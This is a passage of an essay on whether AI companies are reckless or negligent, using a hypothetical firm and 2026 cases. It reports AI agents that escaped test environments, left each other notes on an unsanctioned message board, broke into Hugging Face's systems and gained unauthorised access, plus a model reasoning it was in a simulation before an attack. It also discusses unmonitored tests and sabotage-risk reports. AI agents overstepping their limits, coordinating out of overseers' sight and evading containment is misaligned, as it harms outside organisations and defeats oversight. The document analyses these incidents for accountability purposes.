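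OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, that autumn. In their October letter to the company's oversight bodies, they wrote that staff had been free to disagree openly, and that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, they say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. If the researchers are right, colleagues who now keep quiet have a partial excuse, and some of the blame for their silence shifts to whoever frightened them. Their fear might be reasonable even if OpenAI is right, because they have to judge by the limited information available to them.

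An employee can also resign. *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning* (Milmo, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned because he thought its "culture is broken". Resigning ends a person's part in what the company does next. Staying is sometimes better, because an employee who gets a dangerous test cancelled does more good than one who leaves before it begins. But an employee who stays for this reason should be able to point to something she has changed or has a realistic chance of changing.

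A public warning does less to excuse senior people. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026), Pachocki repeated his concern in September. A chief scientist deserves credit for telling the public about a danger he could have kept quiet. But he can also affect how his company runs its experiments, so we can ask what he did about the danger there.

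An executive might answer that competition leaves him no choice. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among AI leaders that a slowdown may become necessary but that no company can do it alone. This could partly excuse a company for not halting its research. It is a much weaker excuse for running a particular experiment without proper monitoring, which might take a few days to fix.

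Ignorance becomes an even weaker excuse when the warning concerns a particular decision. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, Marcus (2026) relayed a November Axios report, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, that many employees at the two companies believed certain unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. If the report is accurate, an executive who approved one of those models without looking into the objections could not claim to have acted in good faith on what she knew.

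### Who could be blameless

A junior researcher could easily be blameless. She might have done her task carefully, with no sign of trouble and no say over the procedures. Or she might have seen the danger, reported it to someone with the power to act, and had no safe way to do more after he overruled her. She has to speak up when it would do her little harm, but she is not required to make heroic sacrifices.

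A safety lead has to do more, because other people stop looking for problems once he has signed off. His report should state which version his team tested and what they left out. If he had too little time, he has to say so in the summary the committee will read, not in an appendix. He also has to follow up if the company ignores him.

Ignorance is a particularly weak excuse for a chief executive, because much of her job is making sure the right people have the information they need. To be blameless, she would need to have asked how two careful teams could mislead each other, made somebody responsible for preventing it, and given that person the power to delay a launch. She would also need to have made it safe for staff to bring her bad news. A board member who meets her a few times a year cannot inspect the product, but he can ask how safety findings reach the board and insist on a source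 of information that she does not control.

A chief executive and her board could meet all of these standards and still preside over a disaster, for example because an independent reviewer made an excusable mistake. But everyone at the top is unlikely to meet them at once. If ten senior people each had a 90% chance of meeting them, and their lapses were independent, all ten would succeed only about a third of the time.

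## Recklessness in a company, and the excuses it might offer

How much blame a company deserves for imposing a risk depends partly on whether it knew about the risk. The *Model Penal Code* definition of recklessness has four elements: the defendant was aware of the risk, the risk was substantial, nothing justified it, and taking it was a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation.

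In criminal law, whether someone was reckless or only negligent often determines whether they committed a crime. When a statute does not say what state of mind an offence requires, the *Model Penal Code* accepts purpose, knowledge or recklessness, but not negligence. The foreword to the 1985 edition lists thirty-four states whose new criminal codes were influenced to some extent by the Code.

### The four elements

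Awareness is the hardest element to apply to a company. An individualist will say that Northmoor is aware of a danger only if somebody who works there is. A collectivist can apply the functional test, which identifies beliefs by what they do. On this test, Northmoor is aware of a danger if it has registered the danger in a form that can guide its decisions, such as a finding in the papers for a release meeting. An engineer who notices a fault and tells nobody has not made Northmoor aware of it.

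The Code gives no figure for a substantial risk. It requires the jury to consider the nature of the risk as well as its degree, so a probability that would be trivial if the harm were a scratched car can be substantial if the harm is the loss of a region's electricity supply. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Northmoor's one-in-a-thousand chance each year is smaller, but it threatens ten thousand people. Tiny probabilities are harder to judge. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people means an average of 8,000 deaths, but Häggström is reluctant to rest a prohibition on such multiplication alone, because decision theorists dispute whether it is valid.

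The jury, not the person who took the risk, decides whether it was justified. The Code's drafters admitted, in comments that the Hawaii State Legislature quotes, that nobody can state this final value judgment without begging the question. On the natural reading, a reckless company has to know about the risk but does not have to know that it was unjustified. Otherwise, a company that believed its product was worth the risk could not be found reckless.

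The last element compares the company with a law-abiding one in its situation. According to the Hawaii commentary, a court would consider a defendant's blindness or a blow to his head, but not his intelligence or temperament. By analogy, a company could cite a fire that destroyed its test records the night before a decision, but not a long-standing habit of ignoring bad news.

A company can match the average for its industry and still fall short of what a law-abiding company would do. In If Anyone Builds It's *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, critics of the industry argue that observers are "grading on a curve" when they praise Anthropic for its caution, and that even the more careful AI companies are reckless by the standards of a normal industry. There is some support for this view in a survey reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm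 over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. But a wish to slow the whole field doesn't show that a particular company has behaved much worse than it should, and the size of the danger is in dispute. In ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), the reporter says "No one knows" how reasonable it is to fear that AI could bring down civilisation.

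### Illustration: added risk

Ten teams at Northmoor each build one component of a system. Each team accepts a 0.5 per cent chance that its component will cause a disaster, and the ten chances are independent. The chance that no component causes a disaster is 0.995^10, or about 95.1 per cent. Northmoor has therefore accepted about a 4.9 per cent chance of disaster, nearly ten times what any one team accepted.

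The result holds only if the components fail independently. If all ten could fail only through one shared flaw, they would fail together and the total chance of failure would stay at 0.5 per cent.

Each team might have been right to accept its own share, so this is another way reasonable employees can produce an unreasonable result. Whether Northmoor was aware of the total depends on who set the 0.5 per cent figure. If the teams chose it separately and nobody collected their figures, Northmoor never considered the total. But if the board set 0.5 per cent as the limit for every team, knowing there were ten, Northmoor chose a rule that allows a total of 4.9 per cent, and can hardly excuse itself by saying it didn't calculate that total.

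Risks also add up over time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of human extinction for the sake of what AI might achieve. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each release. If each release carried a 2 per cent risk, a catastrophe would be more likely than not by the thirty-fifth. A company that made all thirty-five releases would be responsible for the total risk. But if seven companies made five each, each would have accepted a risk of nearly 10 per cent, and no agent would have accepted the total, because competing companies do not together form an agent.

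### Illustration: pooled knowledge

Before any testing, everyone at Northmoor reasonably puts the chance that a new system is dangerous at 1 per cent. Three teams then each find a piece of evidence that is five times as likely to turn up if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. The findings are independent in that, if we already knew whether the system was dangerous, learning one finding would not change the probability of the others.

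We can update a probability by writing it as odds and multiplying by the strength of the evidence. The starting odds are 1 to 99. One team's finding multiplies the starting odds by 5, giving 5 to 99, which is a probability of 5/104, or about 4.8 per cent. All three findings together multiply the starting odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, giving 125 to 99, or about 56 per cent.

Each team is right to believe that the system is probably safe, but anyone with all three findings would be right to believe that it probably isn't. If Northmoor's rule were to stop a release when any team's estimate reached 10 per cent, the rule would never apply, even though any two teams that shared their findings would have reached 20 per cent. Here too, the findings must be independent. If all three teams had relied on the same faulty sensor, they would have had only one finding between them, and 4.8 per cent would have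 been the right estimate.

### Unpooled evidence

Courts disagree about whether to combine what different employees know, but we can ask the moral question separately. Having the evidence for a conclusion is different from drawing it. Northmoor was therefore unaware of the danger, though a collectivist might argue that it was aware because each finding was officially the company's own. A woman who notices three mild symptoms in three different months, and never connects them, isn't aware that she is ill. She may be careless about her health, but she has not consciously disregarded an illness. Northmoor likewise failed to recognize the danger because it never connected its three findings, so the appropriate charge is negligence.

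The charge becomes recklessness if Northmoor knew that nobody was connecting its findings. Suppose an auditor warns the board that the teams don't share signs of danger, and the board carries on releasing systems because a fix would cost too much. Northmoor is then like a driver who hasn't seen the child in the road, but who keeps driving even though he knows his windscreen is too fogged up to see through.

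Two disclosures by Anthropic show how the distinction applies to a real company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left its bioweapon filters off for contractors' chats for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's disclosure, says that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. If so, Anthropic did not consciously disregard it, and the remaining question is whether a careful company would have found it sooner. Evidence that someone had warned the company about such gaps would strengthen the case for recklessness.

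The other disclosure concerns tests in which Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems. In a follow-up letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office wrote that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest incident was in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter, a critic's reading of the company's answers, also quotes an account in which one model "correctly identified" that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation.

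Stored text does not seem to be enough to make a company aware of something, because a transcript that nobody has read cannot guide a decision. If it were enough, Anthropic would have been aware of an attack as soon as its own model described one. Once staff had read the transcripts, the company could no longer claim ignorance, and repeating the same tests unchanged would have been reckless.

### Companies that publish their own estimates

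A company that publishes estimates of the risk from its own products puts its awareness of that risk on record, as Anthropic has done repeatedly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 said much the same. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. By August the company had raised its rating for misalignment (a model acting against its developers' aims) in high-stakes situations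 from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

These reports are weaker evidence of recklessness than they may seem. A company that rates a risk as very low comes close to denying that the risk is substantial. The ratings are also limited in scope. Three days after publishing the April update, Anthropic clarified that some passages referred only to failures like those already identified in that model, not to all future risks from misaligned AI.

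Critics can reply that even a low probability of an enormous catastrophe may be a substantial risk, and that "low" is vague without a number. They can also question the ratings themselves. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* that rated the catastrophic risk from models automating research as very low. METR, an independent evaluator, did not think the report adequately supported that rating. The review doesn't show that the risk was high, but after such a review, a company can't say it had no reason to doubt its rating.

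Some people inside the companies have given much higher figures. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Newport quotes Hubinger's post in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) confirms the figure. *If Anyone Builds It* attributes to Dario Amodei an estimate of 10 to 25 per cent for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, but does not cite where he gave it.

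Hubinger's figure is a personal opinion, and it doesn't contradict Anthropic's "low". Anthropic was rating particular models that already existed, while Hubinger was talking about AI in general over ten years. A company could truthfully rate all its models as low risk and still believe it was taking part in something with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. The charge of recklessness would then be more serious against its decision to keep building stronger systems than against any single release. The company also could not easily claim to be unaware of that larger danger. ABC7 reports that Amodei, who speaks for Anthropic, publicly warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

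Other leaders deny the danger. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the worries "made up". Someone who sincerely believes this is not consciously disregarding the risk, so the worst charge against him would be negligence. A company that investigates its risks and publishes them is therefore open to a graver charge than one that dismisses them, which may seem perverse. But awareness is only one of the four elements of recklessness. Publishing an estimate lets outsiders check it and protect themselves, which counts in the company's favour when we judge how far it has departed from responsible conduct. And a company that avoids investigating because it suspects what it would find has the same problem as Clifford's shipowner.

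### Competition as an excuse

An AI company might concede that a risk was unjustified but argue that competition left it no choice. The company would be offering an excuse, since it would admit wrongdoing but deny blame. Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, cite Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Bank, who testified to the Irish parliament that if the bank had stopped lending before the 2008 crash, its competitors would have taken its customers within a week.

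Criminal law allows this plea only narrowly. The New York State Senate's *§ 40.00 Duress* limits the defence to people coerced by the use or threat of unlawful physical force, and denies it to anyone who recklessly got himself into a situation where coercion was likely.

Silver and Garofalo look instead for a moral excuse in Thomas Hobbes's account of the state of nature, where no common authority keeps people safe from each other. They argue that someone in this position is excused for breaking a moral rule if she has to break it to protect her vital interests and has no assurance that others will respect the rules that protect her. Her vital interests are roughly what she needs to survive and have a life worth living. Many firms lack this assurance because governments deliberately let competitors drive each other out of business.

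The law and the welfare state usually protect employees even if their employer goes bankrupt. A manager who takes a reckless decision therefore cannot use the excuse that the company was fighting to survive. The company itself can use that excuse only if its survival matters morally in its own right, and not just because of what it does for staff and shareholders. List and Pettit deny that companies have this kind of moral standing. On their view, we can blame a company for endangering people, but its need to survive does not excuse it.

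Even if a company's survival matters, the excuse has limits. Silver and Garofalo require that the wrong be necessary to avoid an overall competitive disadvantage, and that reasonable managers could not have seen a less harmful way to avoid it. The company has to show both. OpenAI paused parts of its most advanced work in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), and stayed in business. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) described Anthropic in June as a $965 billion company, so it would struggle to show that a month of extra testing threatened its existence.

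A defender can fairly reply that delays add up. Silver and Garofalo similarly argue that one clean day would not ruin a factory, but a policy of staying clean while every rival pollutes might. An AI company that always waited a month longer than its rivals could eventually lose its customers and its best researchers. This is a reasonable excuse for small wrongs, but Silver and Garofalo's examples are things like pollution, outsourcing and risky lending. We would hesitate to excuse even a person who endangered ten thousand strangers to save his own life, and a company has a weaker claim to survive than a person does.

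The philosopher Joseph Heath adds that competition excuses a firm only if it has lobbied for rules that would have stopped it from acting wrongly, a condition some AI companies could meet. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, Amodei wrote that the commercial race makes it harder to focus on the risks of AI systems acting on their own, and that he believed legislation was "the only solution". In June 2026, he announced a legislative proposal on testing advanced models. Compton and Lachter (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*, report that he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged world leaders that September to cooperate on governing AI. Bloomberg notes that critics have accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", but a company with mixed motives can still meet Heath's condition, which concerns what it lobbies for. The company would still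 have to show that the particular risk was necessary.

Silver and Garofalo also suggest that the public may be in no position to blame companies for giving in to pressures that it created and benefits from. This seems to affect who may complain but not how culpable the company is, just as a burglar is still at fault when the person criticizing him is a shoplifter.

### The worse developer

Many people in the industry would go further and claim that a careful company is right to stay in the race, because otherwise a careless one would lead it. They are offering a justification, because they deny that the company acted wrongly. Governments use the argument too. When AI companies asked for a slowdown, the US Treasury answered that "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios.

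The argument is sound if its factual claims are true. Suppose a careless rival has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and Northmoor, if it took the lead, would replace the rival and have a 6 per cent chance. Northmoor would then make everyone safer by entering the race, though it would still impose a serious risk. But if the rival carried on regardless, and the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 15 per cent. Northmoor would have increased the danger despite being more careful than its rival. The total could be higher still if the rival responded to the competition by cutting its testing.

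So a company has to displace its rivals or improve how they behave, not just be more careful than they are. It could, for example, develop safety methods that they adopt or win support for regulation. It can easily exaggerate its success at this. Heath points out that in a race everyone tends to regard their own moves as defence and everyone else's as attack.

The *Model Penal Code* has a comparable defence, known as the choice of evils. As *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) explains, the defendant must believe that his conduct is necessary to avoid a harm, and that harm must be greater than the one the law seeks to prevent. The judge or jury, not the defendant, decides which harm is greater. It would be sensible to treat the worse-developer argument the same way and have people outside the company check its estimate of how much good it does by continuing to compete. Even a successful argument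 would justify only the risks the company needs to take to keep its influence, so it would not justify omitting a safeguard that the company could have installed without losing its lead.

### Expected benefits

A company can also argue that its product will do more good than harm. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that Amodei, despite his warnings, insists humanity will come through the transition, and that he earlier wrote a well-known essay on how AI could transform the world for the better. Aaronson is willing to accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction for a similar reason: he thinks AI might save us from other threats to our survival. This is a serious argument, and opponents of a risky technology can't answer it by counting only the deaths it might cause.

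The comparison has to include the option of waiting. Suppose Northmoor's system would save forty people a year by preventing ordinary blackouts, against the average of ten a year that it might kill. Selling it would be better than never selling it. But if six more weeks of testing would find and fix the fault, about five people would die in blackouts because of the delay, and the fix would then save an average of ten people every year. The expected benefits would justify selling the system in six weeks, but not today.

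The people who bear the risk must also stand to benefit. The Code's surgeon may take a large risk because his patient has no safer option and stands to gain from the operation. Most of the people an AI company endangers are not its customers, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology compares them to passengers on an aeroplane rather than climbers who choose to follow a guide up a mountain. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's consent would let a single objector stop any large project. He would settle for democratic approval by a well-informed public, and he says developers must show before release that the risk is small. That seems a fair demand on a company that proposes to take risks on other people's behalf.

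### Whether a company inherits its members' good faith

Coxon's accusation against his former employers could be true even if the people he had worked with were sincere. He said that the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure it operates under. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he did not say the work was fake.

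If a company's employees sincerely believe that a system is safe, their belief can count against a charge of recklessness, as it can for an individual. But a sincere belief that a risk is worth taking can't count against the charge, because people must be aware of a risk to weigh it. When Hubinger and others at the leading AI companies say they earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, their sincerity is evidence that they are aware of the danger.

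A company also does not simply take over its members' beliefs. Northmoor's release committee could judge a system fit for sale even if none of its members did. The company does not simply take over their sincerity either. Suppose Northmoor's board once abolished the channel that brought bad news to the release committee, because the news kept delaying launches. Those directors have since retired, and the present staff sincerely believe the cheerful reports they receive. But the company's confidence comes from the board's decision to shut out bad news in order to stay confident.

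For a company itself to act in good faith, it needs procedures that are really meant to find out whether its products are safe, and that let unwelcome evidence change its decisions. Honest staff are some evidence of such procedures, since honest people tend to report what they find. The original Northmoor had these procedures: it paid for tests, circulated summaries and gave a committee the power to stop a sale. Nobody had warned it that its teams might be working on different versions, so it was not reckless. But it seems right to call it negligent, because it was putting ten thousand lives at risk and could have discovered this by comparing two version numbers.

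## OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to do this. Unlike Northmoor's invented staff, the people at OpenAI might turn out to have been careful, careless or worse.

The evidence is partial. OpenAI supplied most of what the public knows about its internal decisions, and the harshest account comes from a state that is suing it. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published their own report, but it was about the models' behaviour.

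### Who knew what

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to both, the "message board" was an improvised place where the agents left notes for one another without permission.

| Date | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used the message board and reached the internet when they were not supposed to | One internal team saw instances of both |
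| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | A shared internal service broke down, and OpenAI repaired it | Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. The leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant |
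| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | OpenAI had closed the weaknesses it knew about |
| 8–13 July | Agents got out again and, from 11 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate | Responders found that OpenAI's own agents were probably the intruders |

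The July repairs happened to wipe the message board, and the agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. Someone who knew what the board was for might have predicted that the agents would rebuild it, or at least checked whether they had. But the people who led the July response were apparently not the ones who had known about the board in May and June.

Published accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats the state's claim that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of it from Hugging Face. OpenAI writes in its technical report that its own alert exposed the agents' activity on 19 July, that its responders then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and that the two companies connected the incidents by comparing their findings. If this is right, OpenAI's monitoring did detect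 the agents' activity, but only six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended.

OpenAI's two documents also differ by one important word. In the technical report, the company wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the general account that they "should have". Only "should have" concedes that OpenAI fell short of a standard, since a company can say "could have" about almost any accident. OpenAI published both documents on the same day, so it is hard to know which reflects its considered judgment.

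### California's lawsuit and the other inquiries

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The suit also names a hundred "Does", placeholders for parties the state may name later. Bonta calls all the defendants "OpenAI", but the Foundation could be separately to blame only if its directors had formed their own view about the tests.

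In the complaint, the California Attorney General makes these allegations, among others:

- The attack was the predictable result of a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability.
- OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, and went on testing in the face of evidence that its safeguards were too weak.
- OpenAI misled the public by promising that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight.
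- OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", which means that it believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge. They also leave open how serious OpenAI's fault was. Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble, and while ignoring a sign may be reckless, missing one is negligent at worst. In a newsletter reported by The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he made the more serious claim that the company "disregarded red flags".

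The allegation about internal policies makes it harder to blame the company itself. French ties a company's acts to its procedures and policies, so staff who continued a test that OpenAI's policies required them to stop would seem to have acted for themselves and not for OpenAI. The allegation about culture would answer this objection if the state could prove that managers routinely rewarded speed and let people ignore the written rules, because OpenAI's real policy would then have been to continue. David Robinson called the culture broken when he resigned, but that is one person's judgment.

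The legal grounds are public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Stanciuc, the state wants an injunction, an order that OpenAI stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a trivial amount for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted a million misled users, the total would be $2.5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI runs its tests, like an order to pay damages, would not in itself show that the company had been reckless.

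*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as replying that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the state. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed afterwards that their models had hacked real systems during testing. This may make it unfair to sue only one company, but it does not show that OpenAI took enough care. As of late November the court had apparently not ruled on anything, so the allegations remain untested.

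Delaware has opened an inquiry too. In 2025, the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that she did not object to OpenAI's restructuring, and presented the outcome as a gain for safety (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). An earlier plan would have stopped OpenAI's nonprofit from overseeing its for-profit business. A year later, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Jennings's department had served the company with an investigative subpoena. A subpoena demands evidence and implies no finding, but the inquiry could show whether the nonprofit really supervises safety, which bears on whether the Foundation is an agent with a fault of its own.

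### Dispersed knowledge

A collectivist might see OpenAI as a real Northmoor, where warnings were scattered among careful people and each group may have acted reasonably on what it knew. The team that noticed the agents' behaviour in May may have had no say over cybersecurity tests. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but perhaps not what the first team had seen a month earlier. The leaders who handled the July breakdown knew that a shared service had a serious security problem, but not that agents were passing discoveries to each other.

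The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI "knew in late May" that models were reaching the open internet, but strictly, one team knew. Whether OpenAI itself knew depends on whether the team's observation could guide the company's decisions, for example through a log that managers had to check before approving a test.

The case that OpenAI itself was aware is stronger from 27 June. Its monitoring system and on-call staff exist to detect and respond to this sort of event on the company's behalf, and they did both. So OpenAI was aware by then that agents were misusing its network. But recklessness also requires that the company was aware of a risk to other people, and the responders might have thought that the worst the agents could do was disrupt OpenAI's own research.

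If the knowledge was merely dispersed, OpenAI's fault lay in having no reliable way to bring the warnings together. Some of its reforms suggest this: the company says it is introducing clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. Improving rules after an accident does not amount to admitting that the old ones were careless. But people at OpenAI had noticed trouble on three occasions in six weeks, and it seems fair to expect a company that tests hacking abilities to connect them. Failing to do so would make OpenAI negligent. It would have been reckless if it already knew that warnings tended not to reach the people who needed them and did nothing.

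### Faults by managers

An individualist will look for particular people who should have done better, and would do best to start with whoever approved the restart on 7 July. Responders had discovered two days earlier that someone had taken control of an internal service. The person who approved the restart should have asked whether anything similar had happened at OpenAI before, and a search of recent alerts should have turned up the one from 27 June. The leaders' ignorance about the message board would then be a poor excuse, like that of the doctor in Holly Smith's example who had not read his journals.

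They may have a better one. Before restarting the tests, OpenAI removed exposed credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found and reported one of them to the software's maker. Somebody may also have asked about earlier incidents and received an incomplete answer. A statement that the leaders did not understand the earlier signs does not show whether they had tried to.

Hindsight makes it easy to criticise the on-call staff more than they deserve. They had to judge an unfamiliar event quickly, and OpenAI says only that they *advised* that there was no need to stop, which leaves open who had the final say. How much blame they deserve depends largely on their instructions. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. If the old rules required a special reason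 to stop a test, the person who wrote them is more to blame than the staff who followed them.

Somebody may also be at fault for how OpenAI set up the tests. The company switched off certain safeguards to measure what its models could do. This is defensible, because a filter that blocks hacking would also hide how good a model is at it. But monitoring a model need not restrict what it does. OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run them on these tests.

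OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That slightly overstates the warning it lost by not monitoring the tests, because it has since used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. Still, leaving dangerous tests unmonitored is hard to defend. If a manager understood the danger and chose not to monitor them to save money or time, that manager may have been reckless. If nobody considered the question, the fault lies more with the company's procedures or whoever should have designed them.

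Ludwig would expect faults like these to account for all the blame. But even if the manager who approved the restart was careless, OpenAI could still be to blame. A company that lets one person restart dangerous tests without seeing the earlier alerts has a defective procedure, whether or not that person is also careless.

### An unforeseeable accident

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The tests included tasks that the models could not solve, but they kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their original goals. The agents also exploited previously unknown software flaws in an environment that OpenAI had tested. In July, a company spokesperson quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) had called the incident "unprecedented". In his complaint, Bonta instead calls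 the attack "entirely foreseeable".

Both could be partly right. Nobody could have predicted the route the agents took, but OpenAI could still have been negligent if it should have foreseen that agents might get out and harm somebody. Similarly, a man who leaves a bonfire unattended on a windy day cannot defend himself by saying that he could not have known which shed would catch fire.

OpenAI had several reasons to do so. It was testing the models' ability to break into computer systems, and it had studied for about a decade how AI systems cheat at tasks instead of completing them. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model, so the company could have known that many agents would get stuck. Those 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

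Small risks also add up across tests. If each run had a one in ten thousand chance of ending in an escape, ten thousand independent runs would have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one. OpenAI reviewed millions of records of its models' attempts at tasks after the incident, so it works at a scale where it has to plan for rare events.

In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins points out that hacking a website is a crime only if you do it knowingly, and accepts that OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face. Lack of intent would be a good defense against a charge of deliberate hacking, but it does not affect a charge of carelessness.

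The accident explanation is most plausible for May, when the agents' behaviour was new. OpenAI was not unusually inattentive, since Anthropic also failed for about three months to notice that one of its models had broken into an outside system in April. The explanation is much less plausible for the restart on 7 July. By then the agents had reached the internet without permission, and somebody had found them using the message board to move around OpenAI's network. Although OpenAI could still say that it reasonably trusted its repairs, it could hardly deny having reason to expect another escape.

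### What would decide between them

OpenAI could settle much of the question of blame by showing what the late-May team did with its observations. If the team warned a manager who had the power to act, and the manager did nothing, there is an identifiable person to blame. If the team filed a report that nobody had to read, the procedure was at fault. If it told no one because the behaviour looked harmless, the accident explanation becomes stronger, at least for that month.

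Alabama has sought evidence of this kind by subpoenaing the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. A list of ignored warnings would be strong evidence against whoever ignored them, and might show something closer to conscious disregard than to dispersed knowledge. But it could also make employees more reluctant to raise concerns, especially after OpenAI fired three outspoken safety researchers in disputed circumstances. The subpoena followed a letter in which 15 state attorneys general, including Alabama's, asked OpenAI to make sure nobody suffered for protected whistleblowing.

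The internal documents about the restart matter even more, since they might show who approved it, which earlier alerts that person had read, and whether anyone asked for more time. Evidence that the person knew the agents could probably get out again, and resumed the tests to keep to a schedule, would support a charge of recklessness. OpenAI has published no such evidence, but the information it has published supports a charge of negligence against the company, because one part of the company had found the message board and another part restarted the tests without understanding it.

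The 80 or more losses of control could show whether the problem lay with particular people or with the company. Pettit's test is whether other people in the same jobs would probably have done the same thing. If different teams repeatedly saw agents misbehave and let the tests continue, it would make little sense to blame whoever was on call on 27 June, and Bonta's claim about culture would look right. If most teams stopped their tests and one did not, there would be a stronger case for blaming that team's members. But incidents that OpenAI discovered only after July cannot show what it knew before the restart.

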